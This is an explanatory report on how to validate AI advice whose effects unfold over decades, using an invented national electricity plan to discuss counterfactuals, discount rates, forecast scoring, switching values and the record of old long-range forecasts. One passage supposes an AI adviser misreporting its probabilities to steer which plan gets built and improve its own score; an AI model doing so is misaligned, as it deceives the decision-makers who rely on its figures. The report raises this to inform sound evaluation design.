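# Validating AI advice whose consequences unfold over decades

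## What it means to validate advice before its outcome is known

Long-horizon advice is a recommendation whose main consequences arrive ten or more years after someone acts on it. Examples include a proposed national energy plan, pension reform or research funding strategy. Governments have long taken such advice from officials, consultants and computer models, and can now get it from AI systems too. Validating such advice means gathering evidence, before its consequences are known, on whether it is good enough to act on.

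Most tests of AI systems assume that the answer can be checked. A program can immediately check whether code runs correctly, and in an automated laboratory the result of one experiment arrives in time to correct the next. In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) distinguishes strategic recommendations from both cases because the outcomes of such recommendations arrive late, sometimes stay private, and may be observable only through a proxy.

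### How advice differs from a forecast

This report uses one invented example throughout. In 2026 a government asks an AI adviser how the country should supply its electricity until 2055. The adviser recommends that the government build its plan around new nuclear reactors rather than solar, wind and storage, arguing that reactors will provide equally reliable power at lower total cost.

"Electricity demand will grow by 40 per cent by 2055" is a forecast of one future, and anyone with the statistics can check it in 2055. The adviser's recommendation contains conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if the government takes a given course. The recommendation is sound only if the reactors turn out better than solar, wind and storage would have. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because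 forecasts do not show how a decision affects the outcome.

Holland (1986) explained in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that we can't observe the results of two alternative choices for the same case. In the example, let R be the country's result in 2055 under the reactor plan and S its result under the solar, wind and storage plan. The effect of choosing reactors is R − S, because an effect is always relative to some other option. But a country that builds the reactors will observe only R. S is the counterfactual, the result the country would have had under the option its government turned down.

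Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed the same without the action, as when someone flicks a switch, sees the lamp come on and assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The other is to give one treatment to some members of a population and the alternative to the rest, then compare the averages. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can test, and those assumptions are weak for a national electricity plan. The country will change between 2026 and 2055 in many ways besides building reactors, and with only one country there are no group averages to compare. Neighbours that chose solar offer some comparison, but they may have chosen it for reasons that also affect what their electricity costs, such as more sun, less debt or an old dispute over nuclear power.

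Even full knowledge of R and S would not settle which plan to prefer. Reactors and solar farms differ in cost, accident risk, land use, waste and who pays when, and somebody has to decide how much each difference counts. One such judgement is the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. *Model confirmation in climate economics* (Millner and McDermott, 2016) gives the arithmetic. Under standard assumptions the rate equals δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer, and δ is the yearly reduction in a benefit's weight merely because it comes later. With δ at 1 per cent, η at 2 and growth at 1 per cent, damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $5 today. Raising growth to 2 per cent reduces that to about $0.70, while keeping growth at 1 per cent and lowering δ to 0.1 per cent raises it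 to about $12. Observation will eventually show how fast consumption grew, but no observation in 2055 or any other year could show which δ was correct.

An AI adviser also has to choose, openly or not, how to weigh later consequences against earlier ones. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), language models scored a yes vote and a no vote on policies such as a higher minimum wage. In one version of the test, they scored each vote separately for every five-year period out to thirty years. Turning the six scores for each side into a vote requires someone to set the weight of the last period relative to the first.

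### Why ordinary feedback fails

People who forecast tomorrow's weather find out the next day how they did, and after a few hundred days they know a good deal about their own accuracy. Long-horizon advice doesn't provide such quick feedback. If the supplier replaces an AI adviser with a new version every year and the advice has a thirty-year horizon, the original adviser will have had thirty successors by the time its first result arrives, and that result will describe a system nobody uses any more. Forward trials of forecasting methods are also slow. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into long-range forecasting, considered a series of such trials the ideal way to study it, but noted that each would take ten years or more to yield results.

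The late result is also only a single case. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it takes to tell a forecaster's skill from luck. A forecaster who picks the winner 75 per cent of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. At 55 per cent accuracy, it takes 559 elections. These figures are optimistic because the researchers assumed that skill never changes and that elections are independent. Testing advice on 24 consecutive thirty-year electricity plans would take 720 years.

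Checking dozens of things in one plan, such as building times, outages and the cost of each plant, gives a reviewer less information than the same number of independent checks if the errors tend to occur together. Grimmer and colleagues examined the same problem in election forecasting, where every American state produces results in each election. Suppose a forecaster predicts N results in each of T elections, and the errors within an election have correlation ρ. The variance of the measured accuracy is then σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T, where σ² is the variance of a single result. Adding results to each election shrinks only the first term. For one plan with fifty checks and a correlation of 0.5, the formula implies that the fifty carry about as much information as two independent checks would. Such correlation is plausible because a rise in interest rates, for example, would push up the cost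 of every reactor in the programme at once.

### Verification, validation and confirmation

Modellers faced this problem before it arose for AI advice. By the early 1990s, American agencies were using computer models to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe over the long term, and modellers often described their models in the literature as verified or validated. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz objected to both words in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994).

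Verifying a model means establishing that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argued that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in symbolic logic, where nothing from outside can interfere. Their example is a person who promises to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains, but is out when it rains because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but didn't allow for such an event. Models of natural systems are open in the same way, because their inputs are incomplete and the measurements behind them rest on assumptions. Validating a model, in the strict sense that Oreskes and colleagues allow, means showing that it has no detectable flaws and is internally consistent. A computer code can pass that test and still give wrong results for a particular site. Confirming a model means finding that its output agrees with observation.

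Modellers can at most confirm a model to some degree. A good fit with the data does not prove the model correct, just as finding someone at home does not prove that it is raining, even if they always stay home when it rains. Several different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel each other. An error too small to notice over the years with data may also grow large over decades. Oreskes and colleagues cited a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with later events, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. They thought that the same limits probably apply to many economic and artificial intelligence models.

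Modellers have never settled on a vocabulary for validation. Rykiel (1996) listed ecological modellers and others who considered validation essential, some who considered it impossible, and some who held that a model can fail the test but never pass it. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, disagrees with Oreskes and colleagues about more than vocabulary. Models usually contain simplifications that their makers know to be false, so it makes little sense to confirm a model as a whole, and doing so can lend credit to outputs that the evidence did not test. Parker proposes asking whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A storm-surge model is adequate for flood warnings, for instance, if forecasters who use it in their usual way are very likely to be right about whether the sea will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. Parker also distinguishes success in one instance from reliability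 in a type of use. If the reactor plan turns out well in 2055, that will be one success, and weak evidence that the adviser was reliable on electricity plans.

The rest of this report follows Parker's standard in spirit, requiring enough evidence for a stated use rather than proof. Official usage is similar. NIST, the American standards institute, adopts a definition of validation in its AI Risk Management Framework as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST published for comment in August, likewise starts from the observation that evaluation methods vary with the application.

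How much evidence is enough depends on the decision it supports. A government can decide whether to pay for surveys of possible reactor sites on thin evidence, but it needs stronger evidence before signing contracts for a whole fleet. Millner and McDermott make the same point about integrated assessment models, which link the economy and the climate to compare policies. They argue that a model good enough for exploring ideas faces a stricter test once its numbers are used to make policy. Randall and Ogland-Hand (2023), in *Validity and Validation of Computer Simulations*, want that test to be independent of the model's earlier tuning, and want modellers to report many of their results in the form "if this, then that". A reviewer's verdict that the electricity plan is "validated" is therefore incomplete unless it names the use.

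### Scores, hindcasts and proxies

Advice contains forecasts, so some of the evidence about it comes from scoring them. The Brier score takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then squares it and averages the result over all questions. An adviser that gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 on that question if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

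An adviser is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Out of a hundred events to which it gives 70 per cent, about seventy occur. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. If 30 per cent of a set of events happen, an adviser that answers "30 per cent" every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. One common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was ranked above a randomly chosen event that did not, which is 0.5 for guesswork. Manchuliantsau's method for ranking the prospects of start-up companies scored 0.756 on 21 past cases. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.471 to 0.980, a range that includes the 0.5 expected from guesswork.

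A forecaster shows skill only by beating a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or the historical frequency. Suppose one reactor project in five finishes on time. Forecasting a 20 per cent chance for every project gives a Brier score of about 0.16, where lower is better. An adviser that scores 0.18 on the same projects has shown no skill, even though it did better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50 per cent.

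None of this answers the government's question. Manchuliantsau separates calibration and ranking from "decision utility", which is whether acting on a ranking gives better results than another policy would. The start-up pilot did not measure decision utility. Scoring can even be counterproductive when the forecasts influence the decision. As *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out, the decision-maker takes only one decision, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be compared with an outcome.

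Scoring an adviser only on the plan that gets built can reward it for misreporting. Suppose the government builds whichever plan its adviser rates higher, and rewards the adviser by its Brier score on that plan, where lower is better. The adviser thinks the reactors have a 60 per cent chance of success and the solar plan 10 per cent. If it reports both figures honestly, the government builds the reactors and the adviser's expected score is 0.24. If it reports 5 per cent for the reactors instead, the government builds the solar plan and the expected score improves to 0.09, because that plan's likely failure is easier to predict. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) examines the case of an adviser with its own stake in the decision, which gives it a further reason to slant its figures.

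*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several remedies, one of which is to choose at random, giving every option some chance of selection. Governments will not choose power stations this way. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) instead propose rewarding advisers for predicting a signal that correlates with how good the options are and can be observed whichever option is chosen.

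Such a signal is a kind of proxy endpoint (also called a surrogate endpoint in medicine), an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome that matters. The building time of the first reactor, which the government might know by 2035, could stand in for the cost of power in 2055. This proxy would not suit Wang and Pfeiffer's purpose, since it exists only if the government builds a reactor. They also knew how often the signal in their simulations matched the true outcome, because they had set it to match two times in three. For a real proxy such as building time, somebody has to establish the link to the cost of power twenty years later.

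A hindcast provides evidence sooner by testing a model or adviser on past events. The tester supplies only the information available at an earlier date and compares the resulting forecasts with what followed. Millner and McDermott, for example, gave a model of economic growth American data from 1870 to 1920 and compared its forecast with growth in the following decades.

### The order of a review

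A reviewer of the electricity plan has to gather evidence from several sources. The reviewer should write down what the historical record leads them to expect before any test results come in, because otherwise the results will influence those expectations.

1. Extract the claims. Break the recommendation into statements that somebody could check, and keep claims of fact apart from judgements of value.
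2. Set prior expectations from the record. Find out how accurate forecasts of this sort have been over periods of this length.
3. Test the model. If the adviser relied on a computer model of energy or the economy, run that model from a past date and see how it does.
4. Test the adviser. The AI system needs a trial of its own, on past questions whose answers it has not read.
5. Check the advice itself, looking for mistakes and for conclusions that hang on a single assumption. This needs no waiting.
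6. Name early indicators: quantities whose values within a few years should raise or lower confidence in the reactor plan. Choose them before the figures come in.
7. Decide how far to commit. The government can order one reactor or ten, and can fix in advance the points at which it will stop or change course.

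## Turning a recommendation into claims that can be checked

The adviser argues that reactors will provide equally reliable power at lower total cost. Nobody could score that statement in 2055, because it gives no measure of reliability and no probability, and the total cost depends on how heavily the adviser discounts later spending. The reviewer first has to replace it with claims that evidence can settle and set aside the rest.

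### Separating forecasts from values

The discount rate, δ + ηg, is hard to classify because it combines a forecast of growth (g) with a value judgement about time preference (δ). In Millner and McDermott's example, raising the growth forecast alone by one percentage point cut the present value of $100 of damage from about $5 to $0.70.

An adviser that reports only "a discount rate of 3 per cent" hides the assumptions behind it. It might have used a time preference (δ) of 1 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of 1 per cent, or no time preference, an η of 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent. Both sets give 3 per cent. Thirty years of slow growth would count against the second set but not the first.

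Official rates contain the same mixture. Until autumn 2026, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance on comparing public projects, set a rate of 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years. Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that this consisted of 0.5 per cent for time preference, 2 per cent for growth (with η at 1) and 1 per cent for catastrophic risk. They called the growth figure, an average for 1949 to 1999, out of date and recommended 1.5 per cent. They found few good estimates of time preference and a disagreement of principle over whether it should be zero, and they kept 0.5 per cent. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had since cut the headline rate to 3 per cent. A cost of $1 billion in 2055 counts as about $369 million today at the old rate and $424 million at the new one.

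The reviewer should therefore ask the adviser for δ, η and g separately, treat growth as a claim to be scored, and refer δ to whoever is responsible for the decision. It also helps to ask for each plan's undiscounted costs, year by year. Freeman and Groom want these figures for projects that affect later generations, so that people can argue about fairness separately. They also want officials to stop testing results at several discount rates, which makes sense for a ministry that has to rank hundreds of projects consistently. But the reviewer of a single plan needs to know whether the recommendation depends on the discount rate, and Freeman and Groom call long-term appraisals "hypersensitive" to it.

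The end date of the comparison is another choice that readers can mistake for a fact. HM Treasury tells officials to count the costs and benefits of new infrastructure over sixty years. An adviser that stops counting in 2055 leaves out both decades of output from a reactor finished in 2040 and the cost of dismantling it.

### What a claim needs

Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2019, found many that nobody could mark right or wrong. One from 1964, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made that true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1980 forecast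 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check.

Precise wording doesn't help if the data are missing or inconsistent. Another 1980 forecast held that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess from the years around it. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, two sources disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

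Open Philanthropy listed five more obstacles. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and words such as "likely" mean very different things to different readers. There was usually no baseline forecast to show whether a question had been easy. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, because few exercises included a plan for checking the answers, and nobody connected with even the best-known exercises seems to have checked them later. Very few studies were designed to show which methods had improved accuracy. It was also hard to tell how far results from one kind of forecast applied to another. Better wording can supply the missing probabilities and baselines, and a named person can be assigned to check the answers on a set date, but the last two obstacles need experiments.

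A usable claim about the reactors might read: "By 31 December 2040, the national audit office will have reported an average construction cost above $9 billion for the first three reactors, in 2026 prices and excluding interest. Probability: 30 per cent." This has a date, a measure, a source and a probability, but it still fails the clairvoyance test described in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. A clairvoyant who saw only two finished reactors in 2040 would have to ask how to treat the third. The reviewer could add that an unfinished reactor counts at its latest official estimate, and should name a second source in case the audit office stops publishing the figure.

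Even carefully worded claims will lead to disputes. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked experts whether various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and counted a declaration only if at least one verifiable test explosion backed it. People could still argue about when India had qualified, so the researchers rescored the forecasts under the rival reading. Counting India as a declared power from 1988 left the five-year scores unchanged. In a similar dispute, counting the border between China and India as having changed worsened the average 25-year Brier score on border questions from 0.15 to 0.17. A reviewer can also score a claim under both readings, and needs to settle the dispute only if the verdicts differ.

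The probability scale should be as fine as the event requires. The same experts could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round down to zero when a chance seemed nearer to zero than to 10 per cent. Zeros made up 65 per cent of their answers. A reactor accident with a 2 per cent chance and one with a 0.01 per cent chance would both be recorded as zero, though they have very different implications for a national plan.

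The reviewer should write down the baseline beside each probability. For the reactor claim, this could be the share of earlier reactors that overran their budgets by as much. Without baselines, the adviser can build up a good record on easy claims.

The adviser also has to make forecasts for the option it rejected. Some of these can be checked whatever the government chooses. If the adviser expects storage to cost $200 per kilowatt-hour in 2035, that forecast can be compared with prices paid in other countries, even if this country buys none. Others, such as the hours of power shortage the country would have had under the solar plan, cannot be checked if the government chooses reactors. The adviser should record these forecasts and note this limitation, and under the scoring rules a conditional claim should lapse if its condition is not met. HM Treasury also requires officials to keep business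 as usual among the options, and the adviser should forecast that too.

Finally, the reviewer needs a file that somebody can reopen in 2040. It should hold the name and version of the AI model, the date, the exact question, the documents supplied, the settings and the complete answer. It should also record how many times officials asked the question, because asking ten times and keeping the most persuasive answer changes what is being tested. The file should include the adviser's reasons too. Without them, a later reviewer could not discover that a correct forecast rested on faulty reasoning, as it would if the reactors came in on budget only because cheap steel made up for slow construction.

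### Finding the claims that carry the decision

A long recommendation may contain hundreds of claims, most of which could be wrong without changing the advice. Officials find the important ones by calculating what HM Treasury calls switching values. A switching value is the level a quantity would have to reach before another option became the best.

Suppose the adviser estimates the present cost of the reactor plan at $110 billion and the solar, wind and storage plan at $120 billion. (All the figures for this country are invented.) The reactor plan includes ten reactors at $8 billion each, so an extra $1 billion per reactor would eliminate the plan's $10 billion advantage. The other plan includes 250 million kilowatt-hours of storage at $200 each, and a fall to $160 would also eliminate the difference. The table gives switching values for six claims, each calculated assuming everything else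 turns out as the adviser expects. The calculations for all but the political claim also assume that the country completes the reactors.

| Claim | Adviser's figure | Advice reverses if | Adviser's probability of that | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in electricity demand, 2026–2055 | 40% | below 15% | 5% | National energy statistics, 2055 |
| Cost of each reactor | $8 billion | above $9 billion | 30% | Audit office, 2040 |
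| Cost of storage per kilowatt-hour | $200 | below $160 | 25% | Published contract prices, 2035 |
| Interest rate on money borrowed for the plan | 3% | above 5% | 10% | Treasury accounts, 2040 |
| Political continuity | 4% chance of cancellation at each of five elections | above 4.4% at each | The claim is itself a probability | Government decisions, to 2046 |
| Value of reliability | Avoiding three hours of shortage a year is worth more than $10 billion | worth less than $10 billion | None, since this is a value judgement | Nobody; the government decides |

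The reviewer can give demand less attention. Lower demand favours the solar plan, because the country could stop adding solar farms but would already have signed contracts for the reactors. However, growth would have to be less than half the forecast to reverse the advice. Reactor and storage costs deserve most of the reviewer's time, and together they pose a greater risk to the advice than they appear to in the table. If reactors cost 5 per cent more and storage cost 12 per cent less, the two changes together would close the whole gap, though neither cost would be close to its own switching value.

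The interest rate in the table is the rate at which the country actually borrows, so it is a matter of fact, unlike the time preference inside the discount rate. The reliability claim needs to be split into a factual question and a value judgement. The adviser gave the solar plan enough storage to match the reactors hour for hour. If the country accepted three more hours of shortage a year, it could manage with 200 million kilowatt-hours of storage and save $10 billion. Engineers can test whether that reduction in storage would add only three hours of shortage. The government has to decide whether avoiding those hours is worth $10 billion. HM Treasury recommends using switching values in this way for benefits that have no price, by working out what the benefit would have to be worth and then explaining whether that value is likely.

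### Risks that recur

The programme has to survive five elections, each with a 4 per cent chance of cancellation. That chance is small enough to make political continuity look like the safest claim in the table, but the total risk grows with each election. If an event has probability f in each period, the chance that it doesn't happen in one period is 1 − f, and the chance that it never happens in T periods is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^T.

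Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the formula with nuclear war. A 1 per cent risk each year comes to 63.4 per cent over a century. People who add up the yearly risks get 100 per cent, and people who average them get 1 per cent.

For the reactors, a 4 per cent risk of cancellation at each of five elections gives a cumulative risk of about 18.5 per cent. Suppose that cancelling the programme halfway would leave the country $40 billion worse off than if it had chosen solar at the start. The expected advantage of the reactor plan is then 0.815 × $10 billion less 0.185 × $40 billion, or about $0.8 billion. An adviser that used 4 per cent as the risk for the whole period would have put the advantage at $8 billion.

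A reviewer can test an AI adviser for this mistake before any outcome is known by asking it, in separate sessions, how likely the same event is within five, ten and twenty-five years. An answer of 20 per cent for five years implies 36 per cent for ten and 67 per cent for twenty-five. The figure must never fall as the period lengthens. When they started at 10 per cent or more, most of the forecasters that Tetlock and colleagues studied raised their estimates by less than the formula requires.

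The formula assumes that the risk stays constant and that the periods are independent. A reactor programme might face less risk after its second election, when thousands of people work on it, so an adviser may depart from the formula if it explains why the risk changes. Passing the check shows only that the adviser's figures are consistent with one another. If the true risk is 10 per cent at each election, an adviser that starts from 4 per cent will get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is consistent.

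### What stays unscored

A minister could object that none of the six claims covers the real case for reactors, which might be independence from foreign suppliers or keeping an industry the country would otherwise lose. Open Philanthropy acknowledges the same problem in its own grantmaking, where most staff forecasts are imprecise because the factors that matter most to a grant are impossible or impractical to state precisely.

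An adviser can make a vague claim checkable by forecasting a judge's opinion of it. The adviser writes the claim, adds examples of what would and would not satisfy it, and gives a probability that a named panel will later call it true. The forecasting site Metaculus did this when it asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to settle the question, and a panel of three physicists would vote if they disagreed. As Open Philanthropy points out, such a forecast is partly about the psychology of the judges, who may also be unwilling to rule. Some judges will die over thirty years, so it is safer to name an office than a person. The method costs too much to use on more than a few claims, so the reviewer should save it for those that could reverse the advice. A reasonable candidate would be "The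 country will be less dependent on foreign energy suppliers in 2045 than in 2026."

Some parts of the recommendation will still be unscored. No panel can observe how the plan the government rejected would have turned out, or show that $10 billion was the right price for three hours of electricity. The reviewer should list these parts in the same document as the scored claims, with the name of whoever decided each one, so that readers don't treat a good score on reactor costs as evidence for them. The list should also include the choice of which options to compare, because the adviser could be right about all six claims and still have overlooked a cheaper third plan, such as buying power from a neighbour.

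## How well long-range forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s did

The reviewer of the electricity plan has a list of claims, most with probabilities. Before testing the adviser, the reviewer needs to estimate how often similar forecasts made this far ahead come true. By the 1960s, forecasters were publishing detailed predictions about the year 2000, and several researchers have since checked them.

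### How researchers score old forecasts

Open Philanthropy found that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible tend to list old forecasts that came true, while people who think it is hopeless tend to list famous failures. To avoid this selection bias, researchers choose forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

One such rule is to take every usable forecast in a document. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. Another rule is to pick forecasters who are famous for something other than accuracy. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, searched online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert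 Heinlein, and asked the firm Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction. He had first glanced at a few of their predictions to check that they were relevant, so his choice was not perfectly blind.

Scorers then have to decide whether each forecast came true. Mullins's team looked for two independent sources for each one and could decide 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 was a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

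Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a looser test than Mullins, accepting any technology that existed as a tested system by 2020, however early it had arrived. If someone forecast in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast correct, but Mullins would mark it wrong because her window would not open until 2012.

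Scoring forecasts takes several graders because people read the same words differently. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of predictions about technology. According to the futurist Andy Hines, Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 78 per cent and judged most of his other predictions to be close. The blogger Dan Luu put it at 7 per cent. They may not have graded the same predictions, but a gap that wide shows that an accuracy percentage means little unless readers know who did the grading and how.

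The last requirement is a baseline, and the scorings are weakest on this point. Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed. She assumed that the guessed date could fall anywhere from 1 to 36 years ahead and the event anywhere in a span of 59 years. The allowed window then covers about 12 of the 59 years on average, which gives a success rate of 21 per cent. Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the study, did not find this baseline convincing. The baseline takes no account of how obvious each forecast was at the time.

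Mullins also concluded that all seven forecasting methods in her sample beat guessing, but her test could not show this. It was designed to detect methods that did worse than guessing, and when it detected none, she took that as evidence that all seven did better. Forecasts by expert panels succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. Extrapolations of numerical trends did clearly better than guessing, succeeding 49 per cent of the time.

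### The year 2000 as seen from 1967

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. A panel of eight technologists and futurists later graded all one hundred for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002).

The panellists graded the forecasts independently, from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent passed. According to Muehlhauser (2017), the panel gave its best grades to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many uses. It gave its worst to human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles,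 and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Hines later graded the same hundred forecasts and found 49 per cent right and another 25 per cent close, though he already knew the panel's result. Mullins used her own rule about dates to select 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12 successes, or 37.5 per cent. The three gradings agree fairly well.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. This leaves the probability of each item unclear, but Muehlhauser points out that they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent for the second list, so they must have put the first hundred above 83 per cent. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to a hundred events,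 of which 45 happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering "50 per cent" every time.

Accuracy also varied widely by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, aerospace and biotechnology. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were accurate, compared with about 50 per cent at most in any other field. He attributed this to trends that anyone could see in 1967: components had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and each fall in cost brought in more users and uses, which kept the trend going.

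The explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the results. With a hundred forecasts divided among nine fields, each field also has only about eleven, so grading two of them differently would change the field's score by nearly twenty points. The split needs support from a different set of forecasts.

### Later scorings of technology forecasts

Kott and Perconti searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and chose five, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare from these works. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army then made 637 assessments of the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

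The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and forecasts about guns, vehicles, armour and other physical equipment averaged 0.65. The difference was statistically significant whether or not half-right forecasts counted as successes. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright found the same pattern with different forecasters, graders and decades.

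The 0.76 deserves less trust than the gap. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to assess and rewrote hedged ones as plain assertions, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". The scores therefore don't measure how confident the forecasters were. There is also no baseline to show which items were already near completion in the 1990s. Some forecasts on the list contradict each other. One source expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020, while two others expected aircraft lasers that could shoot down other aircraft. An army planning its research in 1999 could not have followed both. Above all, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge, they counted only what the forecasters had mentioned, so failing to foresee an important technology did not lower a source's score.

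The accuracy figure also depends on how success is defined. Counting forecasts that were at least half right gives 81 per cent, and counting those that pointed to a promising line of research gives 89 per cent. Kott and Perconti (2025) put accuracy at "76% or better" when they restated their case for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* The 89 per cent figure is irrelevant to a reviewer asking whether a technology will be on sale by a given date.

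Kott and Perconti also describe a small study with something close to a proper baseline. In 1981 its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur by 2011 and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of skill at forecasting thirty years ahead.

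The science-fiction writers did less well. Arb Research found that Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time, mostly on predictions thirty or more years ahead. Arb also graded the predictions' difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), which the hit rates don't account for. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov because many of his correct predictions were detailed and not obvious. Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. He also made conflicting predictions about the common cold, saying in one place that people would still be seeking a cure and in another that they would have conquered it.

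Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as a thoughtful person might at an unfamiliar task, though he admits he had no numerical benchmark for this. Hindsight could also bias the difficulty grades, because a grader who grew up with a technology may struggle to judge how surprising it would have seemed in 1964. This suggests that reviewers should grade a forecast's difficulty before looking up whether it came true.

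### Population, energy and the economy

Most claims in an energy plan concern quantities such as demand, prices and interest rates rather than inventions, and Mullins's sample includes both. Of its 435 forecasts, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. At least 236 of the predicted events had happened at some point, so forecasters often predicted the right event but the wrong time.

Forecasts about population succeeded most often (56 of 135), followed by those about technology (47 of 128), energy (10 of 32) and the economy (17 of 91). The economy's poor result was the only difference between subjects that Mullins could establish statistically. Among forecasting methods, extrapolating numerical trends did best and asking experts did worst, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. About half the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which also had a poor record on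 other subjects, so it is unclear from this sample whether the economy is hard to forecast or whether people used poor methods on it.

Mullins found no decline in accuracy at longer ranges. Success rates were 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at eleven to twenty, and 36 per cent beyond twenty. An earlier study by the same group, which Kott and Perconti summarise, had found a steep fall, from about 38 per cent within ten years to 14 per cent beyond that. Short-range forecasts also did better in a larger version of that study, with 2,092 technology forecasts, described in *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. The margin of error allowed may explain some of the disagreement. It was three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year forecast, so equal success rates do not mean equal precision.

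For quantities with long statistical records, a reviewer can use a better baseline than a random guess. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six simple statistical models on 136 series of about 150 years each, including economic growth, inflation, population growth and interest rates in up to 18 countries. Each model started with 48 years of data and gave a range that should contain the average of the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68 per cent of the time. They then moved forward one year at a time, repeating the test until the data ran out.

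A model that assumes a gradual return to an average did reasonably well for quantities that tend to behave that way, such as growth and inflation. Its forecast ranges were meant to contain the actual figure 68 per cent of the time. For half of the series, they did so between 61 and 80 per cent of the time at ten years, and between 53 and 78 per cent at 25 years. Interest rates don't return to any clear average, and the best model for them assumed no change from the latest figure, with a range that widened over time. No model was well calibrated at fifty years.

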